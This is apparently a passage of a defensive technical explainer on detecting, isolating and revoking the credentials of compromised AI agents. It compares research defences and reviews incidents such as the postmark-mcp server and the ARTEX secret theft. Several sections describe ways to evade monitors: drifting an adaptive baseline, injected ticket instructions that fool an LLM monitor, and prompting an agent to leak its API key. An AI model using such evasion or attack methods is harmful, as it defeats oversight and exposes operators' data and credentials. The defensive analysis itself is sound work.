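AWS recommends baselines that adapt to normal variation because they produce fewer false alarms than fixed ones. But a patient attacker can shift an adaptive baseline. In AcMAS's version for fixed rounds, the new baseline is a weighted average of the old one (70%) and the latest behaviour of agents the detector judged normal (30%). Xu and colleagues note that compromised agents the detector has missed can contaminate this average, and the high weight on the old baseline only slows the effect.

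Suppose operators update a baseline for tool calls every day with the same weights. The baseline starts at 12 calls an hour, and the alarm threshold is 37% above it, so the threshold starts at the 16.4 from the earlier example. An attacker keeps the agent 30% above the current baseline, which raises the baseline by 9% a day. By the ninth day the agent makes 31 calls an hour, nearly double the original threshold, without setting off the alarm. With a fixed baseline, the alarm would have sounded on the second day, when the rate reached 17.

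The MAD gives limited protection here because it fails once attack hours make up half of the data. If the six hourly values were 10, 11, 12, 50, 50 and 50, the threshold would be about 115.

But fixed baselines go out of date when a company gains customers or adds tools. Abbasi and colleagues found that the ranking of their detectors reversed once fewer than about half of the tool calls used tools from the training data. A sensible compromise is to keep an adaptive baseline to catch sudden changes and a fixed one to catch slow drift. The fixed baseline should come from a period that operators have checked, and a person should approve any update to it.

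### Why a compromised agent's own logs are weak evidence

All of these methods depend on accurate records, and a compromised agent is a poor source of them. The reading agent would log that the customer passed an identity check, because the attacker wants it to make that claim. An attacker who controls the agent's program may also delete entries or stop the logging. The log can still help investigators, but a clean log should never keep the breaker from tripping.

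Better evidence comes from components that the agent does not control, such as the tool servers, the identity service and the network. AWS recommends this kind of monitoring, which can detect calls from unexpected regions or unusual combinations of services. It also advises operators to copy the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations before isolating it, so that investigators don't have to rely on the agent's logs. Outside records can also be wrong if the server that keeps them is compromised, so it helps to compare records from two components. If the records server lists five refunds and the account agent's log lists three, at least one of those records is wrong.

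An attacker could also mislead the monitor. If the monitor uses a language model and reads the same tickets as the agent, instructions hidden in a ticket may work on both. The monitor that did well on the second benchmark in Abbasi and colleagues' tests avoids much of this risk because it sees the user's request and the agent's tool calls but not the tool outputs, where the injected instructions arrive.

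## Does cutting off a compromised agent or server stop the attack from spreading?

Isolation stops a compromised component from doing new harm through the channels the breaker cuts, but it does nothing about messages that other agents have already read. In simulations, removing flagged agents has reduced attack success by roughly half, and methods that also correct the messages have done better.

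### Severing the channels

At the support desk, the simplest way to cut off the reading agent is to remove it from the list the orchestrator uses to assign tasks. Once the breaker does this, the orchestrator sends the agent no more tickets, but the agent can still write to the shared memory, call the mail server and send messages unprompted. The cut also works only if the orchestrator follows the list, and the orchestrator may already be infected.

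Many systems pass messages through a broker, a separate program that holds each message until the recipient collects it. The broker is a better place to cut off an agent because no agent controls it. The breaker withdraws the reading agent's permission to send and receive, then closes its open connections, since some brokers check permissions only when a client connects. It blocks incoming messages as well as outgoing ones because an agent that still receives customer data may find another way to pass it on.

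A network rule can block traffic that bypasses the broker, such as traffic over the shared container network that Wu and colleagues found in one coding agent's default settings. The breaker also has to end existing connections, because many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections.

The natural place to cut off a compromised tool server is the gateway, the service that passes agents' tool calls to the right server. Deregistering the server removes its tools from the gateway's list, but agents that loaded the list earlier may still try to call them, so the gateway also has to refuse those calls. If agents can also reach the server directly at its own address, the network has to block that route.

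If the reading agent's false summary is already in a queue, a broker will normally deliver it even after the agent has lost its connection. The breaker should therefore hold back every queued message the agent has sent since the earliest time it might have been compromised. Moving these messages to a separate queue is better than deleting them, because investigators will want to read them and some will turn out to be legitimate.

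Searching the queues by sender will miss some harmful messages. Once the orchestrator has read the false summary, it sends the account agent a refund request under its own name. To find that request, the breaker needs every message to carry the identifier of the ticket that started the work. It can then hold every message that stems from the poisoned ticket, whichever agent sent it.

### Removing a server from a registry: postmark-mcp

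Removing a server from a public registry, a catalogue from which developers download software, is a much weaker measure than deregistering it at a gateway. An example from September 2025 is the malicious package postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let AI assistants send email through the service Postmark. Developers downloaded it from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The package impersonated Postmark, which says it had no involvement.

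According to Koi Security, the company that discovered the attack, a developer had copied Postmark's legitimate code and published it under the same name. Fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every outgoing email to an address at giftshop.club. The emails could include password resets, invoices and internal memos.

When Koi Security contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without answering. This stopped new downloads, but copies already installed kept sending emails to the attacker. Koi Security and Postmark told users to remove the package and replace any credentials that had passed through their email.

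Koi Security's statement that every download was still compromised is probably too strong. Anyone who had installed an earlier version and never updated did not have the malicious line, and a system that fetched the package afresh at every start would no longer have found the package. The scale is also uncertain. Koi Security assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and from that guessed that about 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Paubox, an email security company, gives 1,643 downloads in total. The two download figures are compatible because the package was new. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, so users had only two days to come to trust the package before it turned malicious.

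OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, recorded the malicious version on 26 September. An organisation that relied on such records to trip its circuit breaker would have leaked email for up to nine days first.

If the support desk had used postmark-mcp as its mail server, deregistering it at the gateway would have stopped the leak, as long as every email went through the gateway. A firewall rule against giftshop.club would probably have failed, because the email service delivered the leaked emails as blind copies and the desk's own machines would not have needed to contact that domain. A gateway also has no effect on a copy of the server that an employee has installed on a laptop. Koi Security notes that such servers often appear in no inventory, so operators may not know what they have to cut off.

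### Isolation as deleting nodes and edges

Research on isolation mostly studies agents rather than tool servers, and it uses a simple formal definition. Take the directed graph *G* = (*V*, *E*), where *V* is the set of agents and *E* the set of channels between them. A detector flags a subset *M* of the agents. Shi and colleagues define isolation as the change to a new graph:

*G*′ = (*V* \ *M*, *E* \ *E*ₘ)

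Here *E*ₘ contains every channel that starts or ends at a flagged agent, and the backslash means "without". The same definition works if the graph includes memory and tool servers.

Deleting the reading agent from the support desk's graph removes six of its 19 arrows, three incoming and three outgoing. New tickets can then no longer reach any agent, because only the reading agent opened them. This stops further injected instructions, but the desk also can't handle new customers until somebody replaces the agent.

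Cutting off the reading agent, as defined here, changes the channels but not the contents of the remaining components. The reading agent can no longer reach any other component. But if the orchestrator has already accepted the false summary, the orchestrator can still pass it to all five of the other remaining components, so the false claim can spread as far as before.

Some defences block only part of a compromised agent's communication. Yan and colleagues describe G-Safeguard, the detector trained on labelled attacks, as mainly pruning a flagged agent's outgoing channels. In a discussion between agents, this has nearly the same effect as removing the agent. An agent with tools needs to be isolated completely, because it could otherwise keep receiving customer data and send it outside the system.

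### Infected agents left in place

*INFA-Guard* (January 2026) introduced attacking agents to start the spread, then compared three conditions: no defence, a defence against the attackers only, and a defence against both the attackers and the agents they had misled, or "infected". By the third round of discussion, attack success was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks when the infected agents stayed in place.

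In these tests, an agent counts as infected if the attacker does not control it and it answered correctly at the start but later gave the wrong or harmful answer. This is a weaker condition than carrying a self-copying instruction, and an agent could also meet it by changing its answer for reasons unrelated to the attack. Still, the result supports the point about the orchestrator: an agent that has accepted a false claim as true will keep repeating it after the source is removed.

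INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, including that agent's underlying model, role, memory and tools. The copy takes the attacker's place in the graph, so other agents still have an agent to work with. INFA-Guard leaves infected agents running and has a language model rewrite their replies to remove harmful or misleading content. The idea is that infected agents recover once correct messages outnumber false ones.

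The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of agents that behaved wrongly or harmfully, after three rounds. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and communicated over randomly chosen connections.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected prompts, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Injected prompts, exam questions | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
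| Injected prompts, arithmetic | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Tool attack | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Memory attack | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

Replacement and correction did better than pruning in four of the five tests and equally well in the fifth. However, the rewriting step probably does more than remove harmful text. It uses GPT-4o, a stronger model than the agents use, with instructions to answer the question correctly. Some infected agents may therefore have "recovered" because a better model answered for them, an advantage G-Safeguard did not have.

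The same tests offer a more direct comparison between two versions of AgentXposed, a defence that questions agents to uncover hidden intentions. One version removes the agents it suspects, and the other tries to persuade them to return to the task. Attacks succeeded less often with removal than with persuasion in three tests and more often in two. Neither version helps much when the detector picks the wrong agents. On arithmetic, attacks succeeded more often with removal (35.7%) or persuasion (26.7%) than with no defence (18.0%).

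Replacement would also need changes before the support desk could use it. The agents in these experiments mostly do the same job, so a copy of one can replace another. At the support desk, replacing the reading agent with a copy of the account agent would expose an agent that can issue refunds to hostile tickets. It would be safer to start a new reading agent from a configuration the operators have checked and give it its own new credential.

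### Screening messages before delivery

A defence that waits for an agent to misbehave responds at least one message too late. *INFA-Guard* reports that its defence must observe a round of discussion before it can identify a threat. Shi and colleagues point out that if an agent leaks data through a tool call, detecting the agent afterwards cannot recover the data. Their system, SAIGuard (June 2026), therefore examines each message before the recipient acts on it.

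SAIGuard works in four steps:

1. It represents every agent as a list of numbers that captures its role, memory, tools and history, and adds the incoming message to the recipient's list.
2. A small neural network estimates how the message would affect the recipient, its neighbours and the system as a whole. The network has two layers, so it looks about two hops ahead.
3. A second network, which has learned only from clean runs, tries to reconstruct the resulting states. It does this well for normal traffic and badly for unfamiliar traffic.
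4. If the reconstruction error for any agent or for the whole system exceeds its threshold, SAIGuard intervenes.

SAIGuard's intervention depends on where a message came from. It blocks a hostile message from outside at the system's boundary. If an attacker has altered a message between two healthy agents, SAIGuard discards it and asks the sender to write it again. Neither intervention removes an agent from the system.

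In the six-agent pilot, one attack changed the combined state of the system far more than the state of any single agent. If that pattern is common, a circuit breaker that checks each agent separately would often detect no agent to isolate.

For the main experiments, Shi and colleagues used eight agents on GPT-4o-mini with three attack instances. They arranged the agents in a chain, a tree, a star and a random graph. Each cell in the table gives attack success, then task accuracy, averaged over the four arrangements.

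| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.26% / 84.58% | 9.38% / 87.30% | 8.49% / 87.95% |
| Tool attack | 54.06% / 40.15% | 18.09% / 66.91% | 9.62% / 88.16% |
| Memory poisoning | 51.16% / 52.73% | 39.65% / 77.77% | 3.36% / 94.26% |
| Altered messages | 13.99% / 77.65% | 2.32% / 86.11% | 0.00% / 88.96% |
| Average | 34.62% / 63.78% | 17.36% / 79.52% | 5.37% / 89.83% |

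The largest difference is in memory poisoning, where G-Safeguard barely reduced attack success. With BlindGuard and XG-Guard, which use different detectors but also isolate agents, attack success was 39.77% and 38.99%. Such similar results from three detectors suggest a shared cause, possibly that the poisoned content had already reached other agents before any of the three systems isolated an agent.

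But the comparison is partly between prevention and containment. When SAIGuard detects an attack on an agent in these experiments, it replaces the malicious prompt with a harmless one, so the agent never becomes compromised. The isolating methods start with agents that are already compromised. SAIGuard is also of little use to a support desk whose reading agent is already compromised, unless the screen recognises the messages that the agent is sending.

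When Shi and colleagues varied the threshold *k* from 1 to 6, the lowest values caused false alarms. These do fairly little harm when the remedy is to rewrite a message. A breaker that removes agents would need a higher threshold, because each false alarm would remove a healthy agent.

### Does isolation harm useful work?

Shi and colleagues argue that removing agents disrupts the flow of information and makes the system less useful, especially when the removed agent is central. This is plausible, and obviously true at the support desk, but their results support it only weakly.

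Isolating agents with G-Safeguard raised average accuracy under attack from 63.78% with no defence to 79.52%, since the system does better without an agent that argues for wrong answers. The argument that isolation also loses useful work rests on the gap between G-Safeguard's 79.52% and SAIGuard's 89.83%. G-Safeguard may have removed agents whose contributions the system needed, or it may have missed attackers who went on misleading the others, and the averages do not show which of these caused the gap.

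On prompt injection, G-Safeguard and SAIGuard had almost the same attack success rate, and their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. In the star and random graphs, G-Safeguard did better on both measures. Accuracy differed widely only on the tool and memory attacks, where G-Safeguard also let far more attacks succeed. This pattern gives some evidence that missed or late detection explains most of the difference, and that removal itself reduced accuracy only slightly in these tests.

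The results also do not show a special penalty for removing central agents. G-Safeguard's average accuracy was highest, at 80.72%, in the star network, where one agent sits between all the others. This is weak evidence against such a penalty, because the averages do not show how often the central agent was removed.

The scoring may also favour repair over isolation. On the exam and arithmetic questions, the system counts as correct if at least half of its agents give the right answer. If a defence removes three of the eight agents and the scoring still requires four correct answers, only one of the remaining five can be wrong, whereas four of the eight can be wrong if the defence restores the attacked agents instead. Isolation would score worse in that case even if it had no effect on how well the remaining agents worked together.

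Shi and colleagues could settle much of this by removing one, two or three healthy agents in a run without any attack and measuring how far accuracy fell. They report no such runs in the main results or the appendix, so the loss of accuracy from removing healthy agents remains unmeasured. It would probably be small in their systems, since eight agents answering the same question are largely interchangeable. The support desk, by contrast, has only one agent that can issue refunds, so removing it would leave no agent able to issue them.

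### Repairing the source

PropGuard, built by Yan and colleagues, keeps all agents in the system and begins by tracing how the harm spread. Jing and colleagues observe that containment is difficult without diagnosis. PropGuard treats each agent in each round as a separate point in a graph and links the points by the messages the agents exchanged. The sources are the points it judges harmful that have no harmful predecessor.

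PropGuard then repairs only the sources. Depending on the cause, it may suppress an injected instruction, clean a poisoned memory entry, or regenerate a tool's output or an agent's reply. Afterward it replays, in order, every later step that depended on a source, so the other agents recompute their answers from corrected information.

Across the four arrangements of agents, tool attacks succeeded 6.3% to 9.0% of the time with PropGuard and 16.3% to 26.7% with G-Safeguard. Memory attacks succeeded 5.0% to 7.7% of the time with PropGuard and 11.3% to 18.3% with G-Safeguard. PropGuard had the lowest attack success rate in every setting, although another defense protected slightly more tasks from tool attacks in the chain arrangement.

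Yan and colleagues also ran a version of PropGuard that prunes the harmful parts instead of repairing them. Both versions use the same detector, so this is the cleanest comparison of removal and repair in the three studies. For random connections, the table gives attack success and then the share of tasks on which the whole system succeeded.

| Attack | G-Safeguard | PropGuard with pruning | PropGuard with repair |
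|---|---|---|---|
| Injected prompts, common-sense questions | 27.3% / 75.0% | 22.7% / 76.7% | 18.3% / 83.3% |
| Tool attack | 25.3% / 76.7% | 10.3% / 86.7% | 7.3% / 96.7% |
| Memory attack | 18.3% / 80.0% | 11.3% / 85.0% | 7.7% / 93.3% |

Attack success was 3.0 to 4.4 percentage points lower with repair than with pruning in all three tests. For tool attacks, however, most of the improvement over G-Safeguard came from PropGuard's diagnosis, which cut attack success by 15 points. Switching from pruning to repair cut it by only three more. Finding the right source seems to matter at least as much as what the defence does next.

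The effect on useful work is harder to judge. For tool attacks, success means that most agents resisted the attack, so the ten-point difference is weak evidence of whether users' tasks got done. In the other two tests, success means a correct majority answer, and repair scored 6.6 and 8.3 points higher. All the success figures are multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests 60 tasks in each test. If so, these gaps amount to four and five tasks, and chance could explain a fair part of them.

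Mistakes also do less harm with repair than with isolation. In one memory attack that Yan and colleagues describe, PropGuard started its search from three healthy agents because they looked more suspicious than the real attackers. It still found every attacker, but it also marked one healthy agent as a source. That agent only had to produce its reply again, and the system reached the right answer.

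Replaying a discussion works when the agents have only exchanged messages. In the main experiments, PropGuard makes its repairs after three complete rounds, when it only has to recover a final answer. At the support desk, the account agent may have paid the refund by then. Replaying the corrected conversation would not recover the money, and doing so carelessly might pay an honest customer twice. A sensible order for a live system is therefore to isolate the suspected agent immediately, hold its messages and everything derived from them, and then use the slower diagnosis to decide which messages to release, rewrite or discard.

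### How far to trust the comparisons

In each of these studies, the researchers ran both their own method and its rivals, and their own method came first overall. This is normal in the field and need not involve dishonesty, since people naturally spend more effort tuning the system they built. INFA-Guard's results can be checked, which is rare, because Yan and colleagues reran it following its published procedure. Both sets of figures below are attack success rates for GPT-4o-mini agents with random connections.

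| Attack and defence | In INFA-Guard's own tests | In the PropGuard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tool attack, no defence | 67.5% | 48.3% |
| Tool attack, G-Safeguard | 13.1% | 25.3% |
| Tool attack, INFA-Guard | 2.1% | 17.7% |
| Memory attack, no defence | 38.3% | 45.7% |
| Memory attack, G-Safeguard | 18.0% | 18.3% |
| Memory attack, INFA-Guard | 6.1% | 12.3% |

INFA-Guard still outperformed G-Safeguard when competitors tested it. But compared with the earlier test, the success rate of attacks against INFA-Guard doubled for memory attacks and rose more than eightfold for tool attacks, even though the undefended system was less vulnerable to tool attacks. It would be reasonable to expect a similar drop in performance if someone else tested PropGuard or SAIGuard.

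G-Safeguard's results also vary. With it in place, memory attacks succeeded about 18% of the time in both of these studies and almost 40% of the time in the one by Shi and colleagues. The studies score attacks somewhat differently, which may account for part of the gap. The two lower rates weaken the suggestion that isolation inevitably comes too late for poisoned memory.

The choice of model can also change how defences rank. When *INFA-Guard* repeated its tests with the larger model Qwen3-235B, tool attacks succeeded only 14.3% of the time without a defence. Another defence, AgentSafe, which controls what each agent may read and send, reduced that to 0.3%, compared with 3.7% for INFA-Guard.

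All three studies use small simulated systems for their main results, typically eight agents that discuss a question for about three rounds. INFA-Guard also tests 50 agents and SAIGuard tests 80, and both defences still work. But in these simulations, removing an agent means deleting it from a graph, which always succeeds immediately. None of the experiments includes an attacker who has copied the agent's credential and reconnects from another machine after the agent is removed.

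## How are an agent's credentials revoked, and how long does it take?

Isolating the reading agent does not stop an attacker who has copied its credential, because the copy works from any machine. The monitoring company Datadog once saw attempts to use the same leaked AWS access key from five IP addresses within 150 minutes.

Attackers can sometimes get a key from the agent itself. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes a case at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. An attacker found an exposed dashboard for an agent, prompted the agent to reveal the API key for its model provider, and used the key for about three weeks. METR estimated that the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits. Isolating the agent would have prevented further prompting, but it would not have disabled the key the attacker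 already had.

Fixing the flaw that leaked credentials does not revoke them. In November 2026 Microsoft found a flaw in Azure API Management, a gateway that sits in front of a company's services and often holds credentials for them. iTnews' *Have I Been Pwned pwned by exploited Azure flaw?* reports that Microsoft closed the access path the next day but warned that the fix did not cancel any credentials taken earlier. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* describes an attacker who used stolen Microsoft secrets to publish malicious software packages in May 2026. The packages soon disappeared from the registry, but Microsoft apparently never replaced the secrets, and the same attacker seems to have used them again to compromise 73 repositories.

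AWS warns that if operators stop an agent's process without revoking its credentials, the agent can restart with the same identity and permissions.

### Why some tokens outlive their revocation

The speed of revocation depends mostly on how a service checks a credential. Some tokens are long random strings that the service must ask the issuer to validate, so revocation takes effect at the next check.

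Other tokens are self-contained. They carry the agent's identity, its permissions and an expiry time, and are digitally signed by the issuer. The most common format is the JSON Web Token (JWT). A service can verify the signature by itself, using the issuer's public key. Revoking a token changes the issuer's record but not the token itself, so a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a revoked token until it expires.

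Self-contained tokens are popular because a service can accept them without checking each call with the issuer. If the support desk makes 50 tool calls a second, those checks would add 50 requests a second to the issuer, and every call would fail whenever the issuer was down. The drawback is a delay before revocation takes effect, which no operator can shorten once the token is issued unless the service has some other way to learn about the revocation.

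### API keys

An API key is a fixed string that a program sends with each request, and many keys never expire. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian wrote the article and sells tools for finding leaked secrets, but the number is plausible because nothing forces anyone to replace a key that works.

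A deleted API key can keep working for a time. Services normally look up the key on every request, but a large provider keeps copies of its records on many servers, and the deletion takes time to reach all of them. Leon (2026) measured this delay for the security company Aikido in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* reports that in each of ten trials, the researchers created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until they had received no valid response for several minutes.

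The deleted keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. PPC Land adds that one minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. One refused request therefore doesn't prove that a deleted key has stopped working, so a breaker should keep testing it for several minutes.

Google first closed Leon's report as "won't fix" but reopened it in May 2026 as a top-priority bug, so the delay may now be shorter. The delay was avoidable, since Google already revoked other types of keys faster. CyberInsider reports that in the same tests, Google's newer Gemini keys stopped working after about one minute and its service account keys after about five seconds.

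The five seconds for service account keys is a little misleading, though. Programs mainly use these keys to obtain access tokens, and deleting a key does not cancel the tokens already obtained. The operator has to disable the service account to stop those as well.

### OAuth tokens

OAuth, which many MCP tool servers use, is a standard that lets a program act on an account without knowing its password. An agent typically holds an access token, which it presents with each call, and a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. The access token often lasts about an hour, and the refresh token lasts much longer. Programs that act on their own behalf may hold a client secret instead of a refresh token. An attacker who steals either one can keep obtaining access tokens.

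RFC 7009, an internet standard from 2013, defines how to revoke access tokens and refresh tokens. The program sends the token to a revocation address at the issuer, which cancels it. Issuers that follow the standard must support this for refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends it for access tokens. Revoking a refresh token should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same authorisation, if the issuer can cancel access tokens. Services that receive self-contained access tokens may keep accepting them after they are cancelled.

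RFC 7009 is an awkward fit for a circuit breaker. It lets a program revoke its own token, for example when a user logs out, and the issuer checks that the token belongs to the program that sent the request. A breaker outside the agent would therefore need copies of the agent's tokens and possibly its client secret, which would make the breaker an attractive target. An administrative function that cancels everything issued to a named agent is safer. Under RFC 7009, the issuer also returns the same success code whether it revokes a token or doesn't recognise it, so the code doesn't prove that the breaker revoked the right token.

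A second standard, RFC 7662, covers introspection, in which a service sends a token to its issuer and receives a reply with a field called "active" that is either true or false. Introspection gives prompt revocation even for self-contained tokens. However, services often store the replies to save time, which delays revocation. If the records server keeps each reply for 60 seconds, a token can work for up to 60 seconds after it is revoked.

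In a third approach, the issuer notifies services when something changes. The OpenID Shared Signals Framework defines how one organisation sends signed security events to another. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events, including one for a revoked session. A service that receives this event can refuse the session's tokens before they expire.

Notifying services that a token has been revoked avoids a lookup on every call, but it works only if the message arrives and the receiver acts on it. Microsoft's Entra has a similar mechanism, and Microsoft allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. Services that don't support it keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. Operators can therefore count on a prompt cut-off only for services where they have tested it.

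### Cloud roles and workload certificates

A cloud role is a set of permissions that a program takes on temporarily. An agent that takes on a role in AWS receives a session credential, which usually lasts an hour but can last up to 12. Nobody can delete a single session, but AWS checks the role's permissions on every request, so a policy that denies everything also blocks existing sessions. AWS recommends taking a snapshot of a compromised agent, then attaching such a policy to its role and keeping the role for investigators.

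If healthy agents share the compromised agent's role, the operator can deny only sessions that began before a certain time, and the healthy agents can then start new ones. This works only if the attacker can't also start a new session, so it suits a copied session credential better than an agent the attacker still controls. Sessions are cut off after a short delay because changes to AWS permissions take time to spread.

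Under SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, each agent has a short-lived workload certificate and a matching private key, and its software replaces both automatically. Budzyn and colleagues describe revocation as a refusal to renew the certificate, so the agent keeps its current one until it expires, and its new connections fail after that. For revocation to take effect immediately, the agent or server at the other end of a connection has to check a registry each time it accepts a certificate.

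Both sides check certificates only when they open a connection, so the breaker also has to close existing connections, as it does with brokers and firewalls.

### Calculating the exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which an attacker can use a credential. It has three parts:

exposure window = detection + decision + time until the credential stops working

Suppose the breaker takes four minutes to detect the misuse and one minute to decide. If the agent's self-contained token has 60 minutes left at that point, the window is 4 + 1 + 60 = 65 minutes. If tokens last five minutes, the window is at most 4 + 1 + 5 = 10 minutes. The table adds the same five minutes for detection and decision to the measured delays.

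| Credential | Works after the decision for | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| Google service account key (not counting tokens already obtained with it) | About 5 seconds | About 5 minutes |
| Newer Gemini API key | About 1 minute | About 6 minutes |
| Five-minute self-contained token | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 10 minutes |
| Older Google API key, median trial | About 16 minutes | About 21 minutes |
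| Older Google API key, slowest trial | About 23 minutes | About 28 minutes |
| Self-contained token with 60 minutes left | 60 minutes | 65 minutes |

The calculation for self-contained tokens assumes that the attacker can obtain new ones until the breaker trips, either by controlling the agent or by holding its refresh token or client secret. After that, the attacker can't renew, and access ends when the last token expires. If the attacker has copied only a single access token, it works until it expires whether or not anyone notices the theft, so a short lifetime also limits undetected thefts. If the stolen credential is an API key that never expires, as in the METR case, the attacker's access ends only if someone detects the theft.

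When tokens last five minutes, detecting the compromise and deciding to revoke take up at least half of the window. Cutting the lifetime to one minute would save at most four minutes, so speeding up detection is usually the better use of effort.

The damage also depends on how quickly the attacker works. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a botnet that used leaked credentials to make millions of calls to language models in about 24 hours, before somebody revoked the credentials. Even two million calls a day is an average of about 23 a second. At that rate, an attacker makes about 7,000 calls in five minutes and 90,000 in 65 minutes. A spending limit on each credential would reduce both numbers even if nobody detected the attack.

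### ARTEX: five minutes from search to theft

ARTEX is an open-source framework for penetration testing, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. An operator sets a goal, and agents built on language models plan and carry out the attack. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search the code-hosting site GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. Their agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the affected companies.

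In one case, according to Help Net Security, the agent found a leaked client secret and used it to sign in to Entra as the application the secret belonged to. It began taking data from Azure Key Vault, a service that stores keys and passwords, five minutes after it started searching GitHub. Its first requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface, but it corrected them and succeeded about 28 seconds later. The burst of errors could have served as a warning, but a breaker would have had to respond within those 28 seconds to prevent the theft.

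Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) cautions that the five minutes come from one observed case and are not an average. There is also some doubt about which tool was used, though that matters less here than the timing. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* points out that Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) attributes the case to agentic software in general, without naming ARTEX.

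Suppose the agent signed in three minutes after the search began. A breaker that needs four minutes to detect the sign-in and one to decide would trip at minute eight, three minutes after the agent started taking data. A five-minute token could let the agent continue until minute 13, allowing up to eight minutes of theft. A token with 60 minutes left would last until minute 68, allowing 63 minutes. Short tokens would have greatly reduced the loss, but no revocation method would have prevented it without faster detection.

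Decoy credentials are probably the most promising way to speed up detection, because an agent that searches for secrets is likely to find them. GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a simulated repository and pointed a version of ARTEX at it. In every run where the agent investigated, it started searching within 13 seconds and found eight of the nine. The model refused to use them, so the test covers only discovery. If an attacker tries one real secret and *k* decoys one at a time in random order, the chance that a decoy is tried first is *k*/(*k* + 1), or 75% for three decoys. An attacker who tries them all at once would still set off the alarm at about the moment of the first sign-in. Microsoft recommends decoys against ARTEX and reports that they detected attacks accurately, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*.

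Other automated attacks have left defenders more time. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that the group Storm-0940 took just under three hours to go from initial targeting to privileged access. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attacker who used one application identity to explore a victim's cloud for about 15.5 hours. A second identity then carried out the main destructive sequence, with more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts, in about seven minutes. A breaker triggered by the first deletion would have missed most of the sequence if it took five minutes to trip. Tripping during the exploration would have left plenty of time, but revoking only the exploring identity would not have stopped the second one. The second identity also held five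 separate tokens, so revoking only the token named in an alert would not have been enough.

### Credentials that many agents share

If the support desk's four agents shared one API key and the reading agent leaked it, the operators would have to choose when to revoke it. If distributing a new key took 20 minutes, revoking the old one immediately would stop the three healthy agents for that long. Waiting until they had the new key would let the attacker use the old one for another 20 minutes.

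It is usually better to revoke a key immediately if it can issue refunds, while revoking one that only reads public help pages can wait. Operators can mostly avoid this choice by keeping a list of which agents depend on each key and preparing a replacement in advance. Without the list, they may hesitate to revoke any key, and a mistaken revocation could stop agents they hadn't considered.

Companies often use a gateway to share one model provider's key among many agents. The gateway can store the provider's key without exposing it to the agents and give each agent a separate key, so a breaker can revoke one agent's access without affecting the others. But storing the provider's key makes the gateway a valuable target. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign in which ARTEX agents took API keys from exposed gateways and applications,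 tested them, and pooled the ones that worked to pay for more attacks. If an attacker takes the provider's key from the gateway, revoking that key stops every agent behind the gateway.

A credential can also exist in many copies even if only one agent uses it. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of a settings file that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses to remember approved commands. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, Apiiro also found secrets in agents' memory files and chat transcripts. Deleting those files does not help once somebody has copied them, so operators have to revoke the credential. They should also find out how it got into the file before issuing a new one, or the agent may save the replacement in the same place.

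### Tokens passed down a chain

Delegation can create tokens that remain valid after the original is revoked. For example, the orchestrator might exchange its token for a narrower one and give that to the account agent. RFC 8693, the OAuth standard for such exchanges, does not require the issuer to revoke the second token when it revokes the first. To revoke both, the issuer has to record which token each new one was derived from, then revoke every token descended from the compromised one.

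The delays can also add up. Suppose each token is self-contained and lasts an hour, and each exchange starts a fresh hour. An attacker could exchange a revoked token just before it expired, then do the same with the new one, so a chain of three tokens could outlast the revocation by up to three hours. This only works if the services that exchange the tokens don't check for revocation, which is most likely when the chain crosses from one company to another. If no token may expire later than the one it came from, the maximum delay is one hour, however long the chain.

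Cloud roles have the same problem. An agent can use one role to take on a second, and a deny policy on the first role does not affect a session already open in the second. The breaker has to trace the chain of roles and add a deny policy to each one.

### Credentials the attacker created

An attacker who can create new credentials does not need the stolen one for long. In October 2026, Storm-0940 used credentials stolen from the software company ConnectWise to enter the Microsoft 365 accounts of ConnectWise's customers. The security firm Huntress saw an application in one customer's account give itself the top administrator role, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The attacker also added new secrets that would not expire until 2028. Revoking the stolen credential within five minutes would have helped little if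 the attacker had already added those secrets.

Even a short delay in revocation may let an attacker keep access. NHIMG's *What breaks when AWS access keys are deleted during an active compromise?* warns that a deleted AWS key can work just long enough for the attacker to create a replacement. A script could do this within a few seconds, even if a person might not.

A thorough revocation therefore follows everything the stolen identity has created:

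1. Deny the identity all permissions, including the permission to create credentials.
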